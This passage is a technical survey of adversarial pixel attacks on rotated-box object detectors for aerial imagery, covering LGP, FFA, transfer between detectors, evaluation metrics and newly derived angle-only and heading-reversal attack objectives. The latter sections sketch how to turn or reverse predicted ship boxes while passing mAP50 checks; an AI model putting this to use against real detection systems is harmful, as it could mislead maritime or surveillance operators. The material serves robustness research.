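Several recent papers try to restore the missing angle gradient for squares. *Ultralytics YOLO26* adds a separate term to its Gaussian-based loss, which for one object is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\ln^2(w_t/h_t)}{\lambda^2}\Big)\,\sin^2(2\Delta).$$

The exponential is 1 for a square and shrinks as the true box gets longer, at a rate set by $\lambda$. The derivative of $\sin^2(2\Delta)$ is $2\sin4\Delta$, which returns to zero at 45 degrees, the largest real error a square can have. This term gives an attacker a usable angle gradient on square objects, which the Gaussian loss alone does not provide. *Enhancing Rotated Object Detection via Anisotropic Gaussian Bounding Box and Bhattacharyya Distance* (2025) stretches the Gaussian of a square-like box so that it has a direction. If the stretched shape had an aspect ratio of 1.5, its coefficient in the KL formula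 would be 0.35 instead of 0.

Near-square boxes can also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Theoretically Achieving Continuous Representation of Oriented Bounding Boxes* (2024) points out that a slight change in aspect ratio can completely change how the long-side convention describes such a box. If a perturbation changes a prediction from 101 by 100 pixels to 100 by 101, the reported angle changes by 90 degrees but the box hardly moves. An experimenter who measures success by the change in angle would record a large success.

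### Measured effects on accuracy

The consequences for attackers described so far are inferences from the formulas. The measurements that come with these losses are of clean accuracy.

In OpenMMLab's *Benchmark and Model Zoo*, Rotated RetinaNet scores 64.55% mAP on DOTA with L1 loss, horizontal matching of anchors to objects, and the OpenCV angle convention. A later table, OpenMMLab's *Benchmark and Model Zoo (To be updated)*, gives 69.94% for the same design with the KL loss. Much of that improvement is available without changing the loss, since L1 reaches 68.42% when the angle range is −90 to 90 degrees and the matching uses rotated boxes. Two point-set detectors in the earlier table score 59.44% and 66.45%.

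Researchers disagree about whether Gaussian losses produce precise detections. Yang, Yang and colleagues present the KL loss as an advance for high-precision detection because of its strong angle gradient on long objects. Zhao and Li describe both Gaussian losses as relatively inaccurate, with high mAP50 but low mAP75, and slow to converge. The two groups used different detectors, and Zhao and Li's was anchor-free, so the results don't show how the losses compare in general.

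The 2026 results show why the threshold matters. On DOTA, the small version of Hu and colleagues' detector scores slightly lower than its predecessor in mAP50 (79.6% versus 79.9%) but higher in mAP75 (56.4% versus 51.0%). They changed the encoding of the box's sides as well as its angle, so the gain cannot be attributed to the angle encoding alone. *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection* (2026) adds an explicit angle penalty to average precision, because the usual version can count a badly rotated box as correct.

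Some new detectors do not change the loss. *Fourier Angle Alignment for Oriented Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five-number box and estimates an object's main direction from the frequency spectrum of its features. It then rotates the features to a standard orientation before classifying the object, and reaches 78.72% on DOTA version 1.0. The method picks the direction with the most energy, and this choice has no useful gradient. A white-box attacker using ordinary backpropagation would therefore get no signal through that step, although a perturbation could still change its result.

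## Pixel perturbations that blind rotated-box detectors

In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced LGP (local perturbations with adaptively global attacks), a white-box attack designed to make a detector miss every object in an image. They tested it on eight rotated-box detectors with DOTA's validation images and on eight horizontal-box detectors with MS COCO. On DOTA, it cut Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 from 83.3% to 4.0% with changes of roughly one level per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

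### Choosing and tracking candidate boxes

Before non-maximum suppression (NMS), a detector has thousands of candidate boxes. If an attack removes only the best box around a ship, NMS keeps the next best and the detector still finds the ship. An attack that targets all the candidates works largely on poor boxes and gives more weight to objects with many candidates.

For each object, LGP selects candidates from the detector's output on the clean image, taking the five boxes with the highest IoU with the true box and the five with the highest class scores. This comes to about 112 boxes per image for Oriented R-CNN, compared with 2,000 for a PGD attack on the same detector. Because the selection uses only the detector's output, the same settings work on detectors with and without anchors or a proposal stage.

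The candidate boxes change as the perturbation grows. A box that covered a ship at the first step may have moved away by the tenth, and another may cover the ship instead. LGP therefore attacks the current boxes that best match the original ones at each step.

LGP selects candidates using the true boxes. An attacker without labels can instead use the detector's predictions on the clean image. Li and colleagues found that this worked slightly better, reducing S²A-Net's mAP50 to 4.3%, compared with 5.2% when using the true boxes.

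### Three losses, none aimed at the angle

LGP minimises its loss, whereas PGD maximises the detector's. Write $b$ for a candidate with centre $\mathbf o$, width $w$ and height $h$, a star for the true box, and $S$ for smooth L1. The three parts of the loss are

$$L_{\text{shape}}=S(w-w')+S(h-h'),\qquad L_{\text{loc}}=\mathrm{IoU}(b,b^*)-S(\mathbf o-\mathbf o^*),\qquad L_{\text{cls}}=-z_{\text{bg}} .$$

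The shape loss pushes the predicted box towards a false width $w'$ and height $h'$, which on DOTA are three times the current ones. LGP recomputes these targets at every step, so they stay larger than the box as it grows. A box with the right centre and angle fails the 0.5 IoU threshold once both sides are more than 41% too long. The location loss reduces the predicted box's overlap with the true box and pushes their centres apart. The class loss raises $z_{\text{bg}}$, the score for "background". For detectors without this score, LGP uses cross-entropy as the class loss instead.

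The false box keeps the candidate's own angle, so the shape loss has no derivative with respect to the angle. Neither does the distance between centres. The IoU can pass a gradient to the angle, provided it is the rotated IoU and the code differentiates through it. For a box with the right centre and size and an aspect ratio of $r$, the geometry gives, for a small angle error $\Delta$ in radians,

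$$\mathrm{IoU}\approx 1-\tfrac12\Big(r+\tfrac1r\Big)|\Delta| .$$

This approximation is derived here, not taken from Li and colleagues. For a ship five times as long as it is wide, one degree of rotation lowers the location loss by about 0.045. Once the centre is off by more than a pixel, each further pixel lowers it by about 1. LGP gains far more by moving a box one pixel than by turning it one degree, so attacks built around the angle need a different target.

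With $N$ candidates, the full attack loss is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(L_{\text{shape}}+L_{\text{loc}}\big)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}L_{\text{cls}} .$$

The formula averages the two box losses over the $N$ candidates but sums the class loss. With 112 candidates, each box's class loss therefore has 112 times the weight of its shape loss. When Li and colleagues set $N$ to 1 in an attack on Faster R-CNN, a horizontal-box detector, the detector's mAP50 under attack fell from 1.5% to zero. The perturbation also became more visible, because the change gave the attack losses more weight relative to the penalty that keeps the perturbation small.

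### Concentrating the changes on objects

LGP adds a penalty on the size of the changes instead of setting a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. The weight of the penalty depends on where the changes are. In the background, such as open water, the penalty has its full weight. Around each object, in an area one and a half times the size of its box, the weight is zero at the centre and rises with distance. Once the detector classifies an object's candidates as background, LGP removes the object from the weight map. It stops when no objects are left or after 50 steps.

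LGP and PGD can't be compared at equal $\varepsilon$ without a cap on how much each pixel can change, so Li and colleagues compare them with PSNR-B, an image quality measure in decibels that is higher when the changes are smaller. A value of 47 corresponds to a typical change of about one level out of 255, and a value of 35 to a change of four to five levels. Because PSNR-B averages over the image, it can stay high even when a few places change a lot.

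### Results on eight detectors

| Detector | Design | Clean mAP50 | mAP50 under LGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | two-stage | 83.3% | 4.0% |
| Rotated FCOS | single-stage | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| S²A-Net | single-stage | 81.2% | 5.2% |
| AO2-DETR | transformer | 85.0% | 8.6% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | single-stage | 74.7% | 10.2% |
| RoI Transformer | two-stage | 86.5% | 20.8% |
| ReDet | two-stage | 83.3% | 22.0% |
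| Gliding Vertex | two-stage | 81.3% | 23.1% |

Despite its name, RoI Transformer is a convolutional detector. It learns to turn horizontal proposals into rotated ones. Its successor, ReDet, adds a feature extractor designed to respond consistently when the image rotates. The clean scores are higher than these designs usually get on DOTA's test images, where Oriented R-CNN scores about 76%. This is probably because developers often train on the validation images too, so the attack may have used images from the detectors' training data.

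The last three detectors in the table kept five to six times as much mAP50 as Oriented R-CNN, but for RoI Transformer this was partly because the attack was weak. When Li and colleagues raised the number of candidates selected by IoU from 5 per object to 25 and then 50, RoI Transformer's mAP50 fell from 20.8% to 16.0% and then 9.0%. They said the attack was also weak against Gliding Vertex and ReDet, but did not report how more candidates affected those detectors.

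Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 also varied with the number of LGP steps, from 7.6% after 10 steps to 4.0% after 50 and 5.2% after 150. It rose after 50 steps because the extra steps went into making the perturbation less visible. LGP's scores therefore reflect a compromise between damage and visibility, and a detector's worst-case score could be lower.

Li and colleagues also counted the predicted boxes that pass an IoU threshold of 0.75. The count fell from 39,341 to 4,055 for Oriented R-CNN. AO2-DETR kept about a quarter of its boxes (52,250 of 198,477), although its mAP50 fell by nine tenths. A box five times as long as it is wide can be off by only about 6 degrees and still pass at 0.75. Many of AO2-DETR's remaining boxes on long objects must therefore have kept nearly the right angle but been given the wrong class or a lower confidence.

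### PGD, DAG and TOG on Oriented R-CNN

Li and colleagues adapted several older attacks to Oriented R-CNN. DAG pushes each proposal from its true class to a chosen wrong class. The version of TOG they used is meant to make the detector miss objects. CWA gives each class its own weight in the loss. RAP attacks boxes and classes in the proposal stage. They also used two versions of PGD, one with a loss on the class scores and one with a loss on the box offsets.

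| Attack | Budget $\varepsilon$ (levels) | PSNR-B | Seconds per image | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on class scores | 8 | 36.1 | 13.3 | 14.3% |
| TOG | 16 | 40.5 | 8.6 | 12.9% |
| PGD on box offsets | 8 | 35.2 | 13.8 | 10.0% |
| RAP | – | 39.4 | 39.0 | 9.5% |
| CWA | 8 | 39.4 | 8.4 | 9.4% |
| DAG | 8 | 45.2 | 24.2 | 4.5% |
| LGP | none | 47.3 | 6.1 | 4.0% |

PGD did more damage when it targeted the box offsets than when it targeted the class scores. The result doesn't show how much the angle contributed, because the attack targeted it together with the other offsets.

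Li and colleagues also ran the box-offset version of PGD with smaller budgets. Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 was 50.7%, 30.3%, 15.1% and 10.0% at $\varepsilon$ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, respectively. Changing each pixel value by at most one level, which nobody could see, thus lowered mAP50 by 33 points. PGD's PSNR-B at that budget was 47.6, almost the same as LGP's 47.3, but LGP lowered mAP50 to 4.0%. Most of the gap must come from what each attack optimises and where it changes the image.

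### Which loss does the damage

Li and colleagues added the losses one at a time to see what each contributes, penalizing changes equally everywhere in the image. The class loss alone brought Oriented R-CNN down to 21.6%. Adding the shape loss lowered this to 10.9%, and then adding the location loss lowered it to 10.5%. On Faster R-CNN, with horizontal boxes, the same sequence gave 10.2%, 4.4% and 2.4%.

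The location loss contains the only term that can act directly on the angle, and on the rotated-box detector it added 0.4 points to the fall in mAP50. If LGP does turn boxes, the turning contributes little to that fall. The test may understate the effect of the location loss, though, because it was added after the shape loss had already spoiled many of the boxes.

An attacker can blind Oriented R-CNN without distorting its boxes. DAG attacks only the class scores, yet it brought the detector to 4.5%, using about 555 boxes per image to LGP's 112. Distorting boxes does help LGP when it has few candidates and a strict penalty, as the drop from 21.6% to 10.9% shows.

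The rest of LGP's strength came from the penalty map. Reducing the penalty for changes on objects lowered the score from 11.5% to 5.7%, and updating the map as objects disappeared lowered it to 4.0%. The choice of candidates also mattered. The full attack reached only 9.8% when it targeted the final predictions after NMS, and 5.7% when it targeted all of the roughly 2,000 candidates.

### Confining the changes to objects

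An attack can also be limited to pixels inside the objects. When Li and colleagues imposed this limit, Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 rose from 10.0% to 54.4% under PGD and from 4.0% to 19.0% under LGP. Much of PGD's effect had therefore come from pixels outside the objects. A convolutional detector uses an object's surroundings as well as the object, so water next to a ship can influence the ship's score.

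According to Li and colleagues, restricting a perturbation to the objects with a mask after the attack has learned it destroys the perturbation. Computing a perturbation for the objects alone could use the permitted pixels better. A later attack did this and brought Oriented R-CNN down to 3.3%, so confining the changes to objects does not in itself protect the detector.

### Attacking the features

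In *FFA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) aimed their foreground feature approximation attack at the backbone, the network that extracts features before the detector predicts any boxes. They hoped that attacking these features would transfer better between detectors than attacking the boxes, because detectors with very different box predictors often use the same type of backbone.

FFA first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the boxes with a class score above 0.75. It then superimposes ten training images, which gives a blend with no recognisable object. It cuts the same boxes out of the attacked image and the blend, and passes both sets through the early layers of the backbone. The main loss compares the resulting feature values, $f$ for the attacked image and $\tilde f$ for the blend, summed over all rows, columns and channels:

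$$L_{\text{feat}}=\sum_{i} f_i\,\ln\frac{f_i}{\tilde f_i}.$$

Lowering this loss makes a ship's features resemble those of a jumble. Two other terms each have a tenth of the weight. The first pushes the predicted class towards background and the centre of the predicted box away from the true centre. The second penalises the total change to the image, which limits the attack's visibility. The box part of the first term uses only the distance between centres, so FFA, like LGP, has no angle target.

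In the *FFA* preprint's tests on Oriented R-CNN, the feature loss alone reduced mAP50 to 11.2%, adding the prediction terms brought it to 8.9%, and adding the visibility penalty as well brought it to 3.3%. The last drop is odd, because a penalty on the changes should make an attack harder. The number of steps has the same effect as in LGP, with mAP50 at 34.2% after one step, 3.3% after 50 and 6.8% after 100. A reviewer for the journal asked why the attack used only early features, not deeper ones. The preprint's tests don't answer this, because they vary only the losses and the number of steps.

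### Transfer between detectors

Zhu and colleagues tested FFA on seven rotated-box detectors, using 1,500 selected squares cut from DOTA images. The table shows the mAP50 scores from the published *FFA* article. Rows are the detectors used to compute the perturbations, and columns are the detectors attacked with them. White-box results are in bold.

| Computed on | Oriented R-CNN | Gliding Vertex | RoI Transformer | ReDet | S²A-Net | Rotated RetinaNet | Rotated FCOS |
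|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.1 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| Oriented R-CNN | **3.3** | 14.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| Gliding Vertex | 27.2 | **21.6** | 30.5 | 52.8 | 29.5 | 25.7 | 30.6 |
| RoI Transformer | 31.9 | 26.2 | **18.0** | 55.0 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| ReDet | 50.2 | 50.6 | 53.0 | **19.6** | 53.4 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| S²A-Net | 39.3 | 38.9 | 47.8 | 55.4 | **4.5** | 43.6 | 48.2 |
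| Rotated RetinaNet | 49.3 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 51.0 | **8.5** | 41.5 |
| Rotated FCOS | 35.1 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 46.3 | **9.2** |

A white-box attack should never do less damage than a transfer attack, but on Gliding Vertex it does. Perturbations computed on Gliding Vertex itself leave it at 21.6%, while those computed on Oriented R-CNN leave it at 14.2%. The published figures show the same pattern for TOG, CWA and LGP. Larger perturbations can't fully explain this, because TOG's changes are less visible when computed on Oriented R-CNN than on Gliding Vertex, yet they still do more damage to Gliding Vertex (26.8% against 29.4%). The white-box attacks on this detector must have missed more damaging perturbations, so its apparent robustness is at least partly false.

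RoI Transformer also comes close to breaking the rule, with 18.0% under the white-box attack and 19.0% under transfer from Oriented R-CNN. ReDet passes easily, but that doesn't prove it is robust, since every attack in the table might be weak against it.

The three detectors with high white-box scores also all start from horizontal proposals and rotate the boxes later, whereas Oriented R-CNN proposes rotated boxes from the start. Starting with rotated proposals may hinder the attacks, but neither LGP's tests nor FFA's isolate that effect.

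FFA beats LGP in all seven white-box comparisons, usually by a point or two. These margins are uncertain because five of the seven LGP scores may be copied from earlier results rather than taken from new runs. They match to the decimal the scores Li and colleagues had published, although the images and the clean scores differ.

Perturbations from Oriented R-CNN do the most damage when transferred, leaving the other six detectors at an average of 20%, compared with 54% for those from ReDet. Perturbation size partly explains this difference, as FFA's changes are most visible on Oriented R-CNN and least visible on ReDet.

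Li and colleagues had already found a similar asymmetry with LGP. Perturbations from Oriented R-CNN brought S²A-Net to 24.7% and the transformer AO2-DETR to 32.3%. Perturbations from AO2-DETR left Oriented R-CNN at 51.5% and S²A-Net at 49.5%, while those from S²A-Net left Oriented R-CNN at 38.7% and AO2-DETR at 37.0%. Li and colleagues also combined perturbations from two detectors, but their printed DOTA results repeat other rows of the same table and look like a misprint.

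An attacker who doesn't know which rotated-box detector is in use can still severely impair it with perturbations crafted against Oriented R-CNN. But these tests favour the attacker because almost all the detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone, so they provide little evidence about transfer to detectors with other backbones.

### Whether rotation-equivariant features help

ReDet is the exception, with a modified backbone called ReResNet-50. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, explain the idea behind it. A network $\Phi$ is equivariant to a rotation $T$ if rotating the image changes the features in a predictable way, given by $T'$:

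$$\Phi(T I)=T'\,\Phi(I).$$

An ordinary convolutional network has to learn separate filters for a ship pointing north and a ship pointing east, while an equivariant network applies one filter at several orientations. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the feature maps turn with it and move to the channels for the new orientation. ReDet is only approximately equivariant, because when it halves the resolution of a feature map with an even number of rows and columns, its filters sample different points before and after a rotation.

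Equivariance does not rule out adversarial perturbations. Substituting $I+\delta$ for $I$ in the definition gives

$$\Phi\big(T(I+\delta)\big)=T'\,\Phi(I+\delta).$$

If a perturbation $\delta$ hides a ship pointing north from an exactly equivariant detector, it follows that $\delta$ turned by 90 degrees hides the same ship pointing east. The detector is therefore equally vulnerable in both orientations, but equivariance does not limit how vulnerable it is. Sharing filters might still make the features harder to disturb, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

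Perturbations from four of the other six detectors do less damage to ReDet than to any other target, but those from Rotated RetinaNet and Rotated FCOS do not. ReDet's own perturbations transfer poorly to the other detectors. This suggests that ReDet's features differ from theirs, which would protect it from transfer attacks without making it robust. Its white-box score of about 20% is similar to that of RoI Transformer, which has no equivariant backbone.

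### Comparison with natural corruption

He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, tested eleven rotated-box detectors on non-adversarial image corruption. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to DOTA's test images at five levels of severity. In a second test, they added clouds extracted from Landsat 8 images to the test images. Their main measure is the share of its clean mAP50 that a detector keeps. The next table compares this with the share that six of the detectors keep under LGP, calculated from the scores above.

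| Detector | Kept under LGP | Kept under 19 corruptions | Kept under clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDet | 26% | 59.9% | 86.3% |
| RoI Transformer | 24% | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 14% | 54.6% | 80.6% |
| S²A-Net | 6% | 53.8% | 80.2% |
| Rotated FCOS | 6% | 54.5% | 80.7% |
| Oriented R-CNN | 5% | 53.7% | 80.1% |

A corruption test is a poor guide to which detector will withstand an attack. ReDet comes first in every column, but the order of the others differs between natural corruption and LGP. RoI Transformer is the least robust of all eleven detectors to natural corruption and second here under LGP. LGP reduces its share to 10% with 50 candidates per object selected by IoU. Apart from ReDet, the detectors are within about two points of one another under the 19 corruptions, while their shares under LGP differ by a factor of five.

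He and colleagues attribute ReDet's lead to its rotation-invariant features, but their own backbone experiments leave room for another explanation. With a ConvNeXt-T backbone, which is about the same size as ResNet-50 and isn't rotation-equivariant, RoI Transformer kept 63.8% under corruption, more than ReDet, so a different backbone can evidently bring that much robustness without equivariance. ReDet's lead is also largest in conditions unlike an adversarial perturbation. It scored 63.1% to RoI Transformer's 49.2% in fog, but 24.7% to 19.8% under Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel, as an adversarial perturbation does.

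A fair test of equivariance under attack would need two detectors that differ only in equivariance and a white-box attack strong enough to pass the transfer check on both. The comparison of ReDet with RoI Transformer comes closest, but LGP's default settings were too weak to show how vulnerable RoI Transformer was.

### Attacks since 2024

The newest detector in the LGP and FFA tests is AO2-DETR, from 2022, so the results don't cover the real-time transformers of 2026 or the angle encodings that came with them.

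More recent work on aerial images has not filled the gap. In *AdvYOLO*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven YOLO detectors on datasets that included HRSC2016, a ship dataset. Their attack uses a version of IoU with no angle, so the boxes appear to be horizontal, even though HRSC2016 is widely used for rotated ones. With a simple iterated FGSM and a perturbation budget of 20 levels, they removed about 99% of a detector's mAP in white-box attacks, but less than 25% when they transferred the perturbations to another YOLO version.

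They attributed the poor transfer to the different convolutional blocks in each version, and built a source model that runs three kinds of block side by side. An attack using this model, a loss over all candidate boxes and two standard techniques for improving transfer cut the other detectors' mAP by an average of 90.71% on HRSC2016 and 67.53% on NWPU VHR-10, an aerial dataset with ten classes. The simple attack's poor transfer supports the suspicion that a shared backbone inflates the transfer results on rotated-box detectors, although the attacks and the accuracy measures differ.

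*ColorFD* (2026) presents a physical attack that works without access to the detector's gradients. It tests the attack on aircraft from DIOR, a dataset whose original labels are horizontal boxes.

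## Attacks on the predicted angle

An adversarial perturbation could rotate a ship's predicted box without changing its class, centre or size. The detector would still report the right number of ships in the right places, so checking the count would not expose the attack, but any direction taken from the boxes would be wrong. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *ARS-DETR* that angle errors affect later tasks such as estimating an object's heading and identifying its exact type.

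### How far a box has to turn

How quickly a turn lowers rotated IoU depends on the object's aspect ratio. Take two boxes with sides $r$ and 1 and the same centre, one turned by an angle $d$ relative to the other. While $\tan(d/2)<1/r$, all four corners of each box stick out of the other, and the boxes share an octagon. Two corners stick out past the short sides by a distance $e_1$ and two past the long sides by $e_2$:

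$$e_1=\tfrac12(r\cos d+\sin d-r),\qquad e_2=\tfrac12(r\sin d+\cos d-1).$$

A corner that sticks out by $e$ is a right-angled triangle with area $e^2/(2\sin d\cos d)$. Subtracting all four triangles from the area of the box gives

$$\text{overlap}=r-\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{\sin d\cos d},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{overlap}}{2r-\text{overlap}}.$$

At larger angles the boxes cross in an X and share a parallelogram of area $1/\sin d$, so the IoU is $1/(2r\sin d-1)$. Zeng and colleagues give an equivalent formula. The table shows the consequences for boxes that start out perfectly aligned.

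| Aspect ratio | Turn that brings IoU to 0.75 | Turn that brings IoU to 0.5 | Lowest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26° | never | 0.71 (at 45°) |
| 1.5 | 21° | 90° | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16° | 47° | 0.33 |
| 3 | 11° | 28° | 0.20 |
| 5 | 6.5° | 16° | 0.11 |
| 10 | 3.3° | 8° | 0.05 |

Ships are the most exposed because their boxes are long and narrow. The user guide to RSDD-SAR, a dataset of radar images in which ships have rotated boxes, shows a sample ship about 78 pixels long and 16 wide (海军航空大学, *舰船斜框检测数据集使用说明*, 2022). Its aspect ratio is 4.8, so turning a detector's box by about 16 degrees would make it count as a miss at the 0.5 IoU threshold. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a ratio of 2.5, and its box would have to turn 35 degrees. An airliner is about as long as its wingspan, so its box is nearly square and no turn brings the IoU down to 0.5.

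Real predictions also have errors in size and position, which leave less room for an error in the angle. For a ship with an aspect ratio of 5, an angle error of 6.5 degrees lowers the IoU to 0.75 if the predicted box is otherwise exact. If the box is also 10% too long and 10% too wide, 4.5 degrees is enough. The angle error that lowers the IoU to 0.5 falls only slightly, from 16 degrees to 15.

### What mAP50 misses

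An attacker could rotate the predicted box of every aircraft in DOTA by 45 degrees and barely lower mAP50. Rotating every ship's box by 10 degrees would also have little effect on mAP50, but a course extrapolated from one of those boxes would be 17 kilometres off after 100 kilometres.

Even without an attack, detectors with similar mAP50 can differ more widely in mAP75. Zeng and colleagues compared seven rotated-box detectors on DOTA and found that they scored between 72.5% and 75.3% in mAP50, but between 39.8% and 46.6% in mAP75. S²A-Net ranked first in mAP50 and second to last in mAP75. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend mAP75. They prefer it to the common average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 because the lenient thresholds raise that average even when the angles are poor. But mAP75 also falls when a box has the wrong size or position, so a drop under attack does not prove that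 the attack changed the predicted angles.

*Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection* proposes measures of the angle itself. Its orientation-aware average precision multiplies the IoU by a weight before applying the threshold:

$$W=1-\sqrt{\frac{|\Delta|}{90^\circ}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the angle error, at most 90 degrees. The square root makes small errors expensive, and one degree already costs 10%. At a threshold of 0.5 the score is called OAP50. By the IoU formula above, a box with an aspect ratio of 5 fails OAP50 after a turn of about 8 degrees instead of 16, and a square one fails after 14 degrees.

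The next table gives clean scores on DOTA for Oriented R-CNN and for GradOrient, the paper's detector, which learns to predict rotated boxes from horizontal labels. The mAP50-style scores for Oriented R-CNN come from an earlier study, so its scores in the two columns may come from different trained networks.

| Class | GradOrient AP50 | GradOrient OAP50 | Oriented R-CNN AP50 | Oriented R-CNN OAP50 |
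|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 88.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| Large vehicle | 77.9 | 76.4 | 84.9 | 83.7 |
| Small vehicle | 71.1 | 63.8 | 68.6 | 62.9 |
| Harbour | 71.5 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 63.3 |
| Plane | 89.4 | 64.9 | 89.3 | 73.6 |
| Helicopter | 56.0 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 17.8 |

Planes' scores fall far more than ships', as expected from the geometry, because AP50 filters out badly turned ships but accepts a plane at any angle. Some of the drop may not come from turned boxes. OAP50 takes the angle from the long side, so swapping the long and short sides of a nearly square box counts as a 90-degree error and makes the weight zero. The paper excludes DOTA's storage tanks, roundabouts and baseball diamonds from the score but keeps planes and helicopters.

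Two simpler measures use only the detections that count as matches at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AngleGap is the average angle error of these detections, and AngleAcc is the share of them with an error within 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. Oriented R-CNN has an AngleGap of 3.0 degrees on DOTA, with 91% of its matched boxes within 5 degrees. An attack that turned every ship's predicted box by 10 degrees would be easy to see in comparison with those figures.

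A stronger attack might not raise AngleGap. Once a ship's box has turned by more than 16 degrees, its IoU falls below 0.5 and AngleGap excludes it. If an attack turned half of the ships' boxes by 60 degrees and left the rest unchanged, AngleGap would not rise. A better measure for attacks would pair each object's boxes from before and after the attack by class and distance between centres, and record the change in angle whatever the IoU.

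### An objective for the angle alone

An attack that only turns boxes has to raise the angle error and hold everything else still. In general terms, the attacker would look for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i\Big[\sin^2(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)-\lambda\,D_i\Big].$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the predicted angle of object $i$ and $\theta_i^*$ the true one. $D_i$ measures how far the class score, centre and size have moved from their values on the clean image, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalises those changes. This objective is derived here and has not been published or tested as an attack. The squared sine avoids the boundary discontinuity and peaks at 90 degrees, the largest real error. An attacker interested mainly in ships could also weight each object by its aspect ratio, as Zeng and colleagues do with the angle loss in training.

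An attack that turns a box also needs to keep its class score from falling, because the detector ranks boxes by that score. If the score drops, non-maximum suppression (NMS) may keep an unturned box for the same ship instead. These two aims may conflict in a two-stage detector, because a turned proposal makes the second stage extract features at the wrong angle, which could lower the class score.

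A test on horizontal boxes also suggests combining the score with the geometry. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) compared several losses for patches that attack detectors in driving scenes. Lowering IoU alone brought no benefit, but lowering the product of IoU and a confidence score made the patches transfer better to other detectors. An equivalent attack on the angle would raise the product of each box's squared sine and its class score. This would direct the attack at the boxes most likely to survive and also reward it for keeping their scores high.

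The derivative of $\sin^2\Delta$ is $\sin2\Delta$, which is zero when the predicted angle is exactly right. The attack therefore needs a random start or an existing error, which it then increases in the same direction. Several candidate boxes may cover one ship. If one is 2 degrees off clockwise and another is 2 degrees off anticlockwise, the objective rotates them further apart, and the resulting changes to shared pixels may partly cancel.

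An attacker could instead choose a false angle $\tau_i$ for each object and minimise $\sin^2(\theta_i-\tau_i)$. All the candidates for a ship would then turn the same way. For a target 45 degrees from the true angle, the derivative has its largest possible size at the start and falls to zero on arrival. A target at 90 degrees offers no such advantage, because

$$\sin^2(\Delta-90^\circ)=1-\sin^2\Delta,$$

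so minimising it is the same as maximising the original error.

The chosen-angle attack is harder because it must produce a particular angle, whereas any turn of more than 16 degrees pushes the ship's box below the 0.5 IoU threshold. But it can do more harm because it may be harder to notice. Random turns of the predicted boxes in a row of moored ships would look suspicious, while turning them all by the same 12 degrees might not. The 12-degree turn would also pass an mAP50 check because it is below the 16-degree limit.

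### Reversing a ship's heading

A 180-degree error in the predicted angle doesn't change a rotated box, but it matters when the detector also predicts which end of a ship is the bow. *Position Detection and Direction Prediction for Arbitrary-Oriented Ships* (2018) describes a detector that numbers the four sides of the rotated box and predicts which one is at the bow. Yang and colleagues likewise treat finding an object's head as a step after finding its rotated box, and report that a detector can do it accurately.

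If a detector predicts heading by classifying which of the box's four sides is the bow, an attacker can reverse the heading by raising the score of the opposite side while keeping the rest of the output unchanged. The box does not move, so neither mAP75 nor OAP50 changes, but a ship entering a port appears to be leaving it. For a detector that predicts heading as an angle over the full circle, a suitable objective is $1-\cos\Delta$, which peaks at 180 degrees. The squared sine would not work because it is zero at 180 degrees.

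Existing datasets have the labels needed to test whether an attack can reverse a ship's predicted heading. *FGSD* (2020), a dataset of ships in satellite images, records a vector from each ship's centre to its head. It notes that HRSC2016 marks the ship's V-shaped point and that DOTA indicates orientation by the corner at which the annotator started. Bow and stern often differ only in small details, so reversing the predicted heading may take a smaller perturbation than turning it by 90 degrees, which would conflict with the ship's whole outline. Nobody appears to have tested this.

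### Side effects in crowded scenes

Turning one box can also make NMS delete the boxes next to it. In the invented row of moored ships, each 100 by 20 pixels and 5 pixels from the next, the correct boxes do not touch. If an attacker turns one ship's box by about 28 degrees around its centre, its IoU with the boxes on both sides reaches 0.1, the usual threshold for rotated NMS. If the turned box is the most confident of the three, NMS deletes both neighbours, and the detector loses three ships, including the one whose box was turned. If it is the least confident, NMS deletes only the turned box, and the detector loses one ship.

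If all the boxes in the row turn together, they stay parallel and do not touch until they have turned by 37 degrees. The IoU between neighbours reaches 0.1 only at about 52 degrees. At 90 degrees the boxes lie lengthwise along the row and overlap so much that NMS keeps at most one in four.

Very long objects can produce the opposite failure, duplicate detections. Two boxes that cross at right angles on the same ship have an IoU of $1/(2r-1)$, which falls below 0.1 when the aspect ratio $r$ exceeds 5.5. NMS then keeps both. At an aspect ratio of 10, it also keeps two candidates whose angles differ by more than 33 degrees. An untargeted attack that increases the angle between candidates could therefore add false detections as well as degrade correct ones.

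These figures come from geometry alone, but attacks that exploit duplicate removal (NMS) already exist. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) lists one from 2023, Phantom Sponges. Transformer detectors without NMS would not suffer these side effects, and a turned box would remain a single box.

### Published attacks that involve an angle

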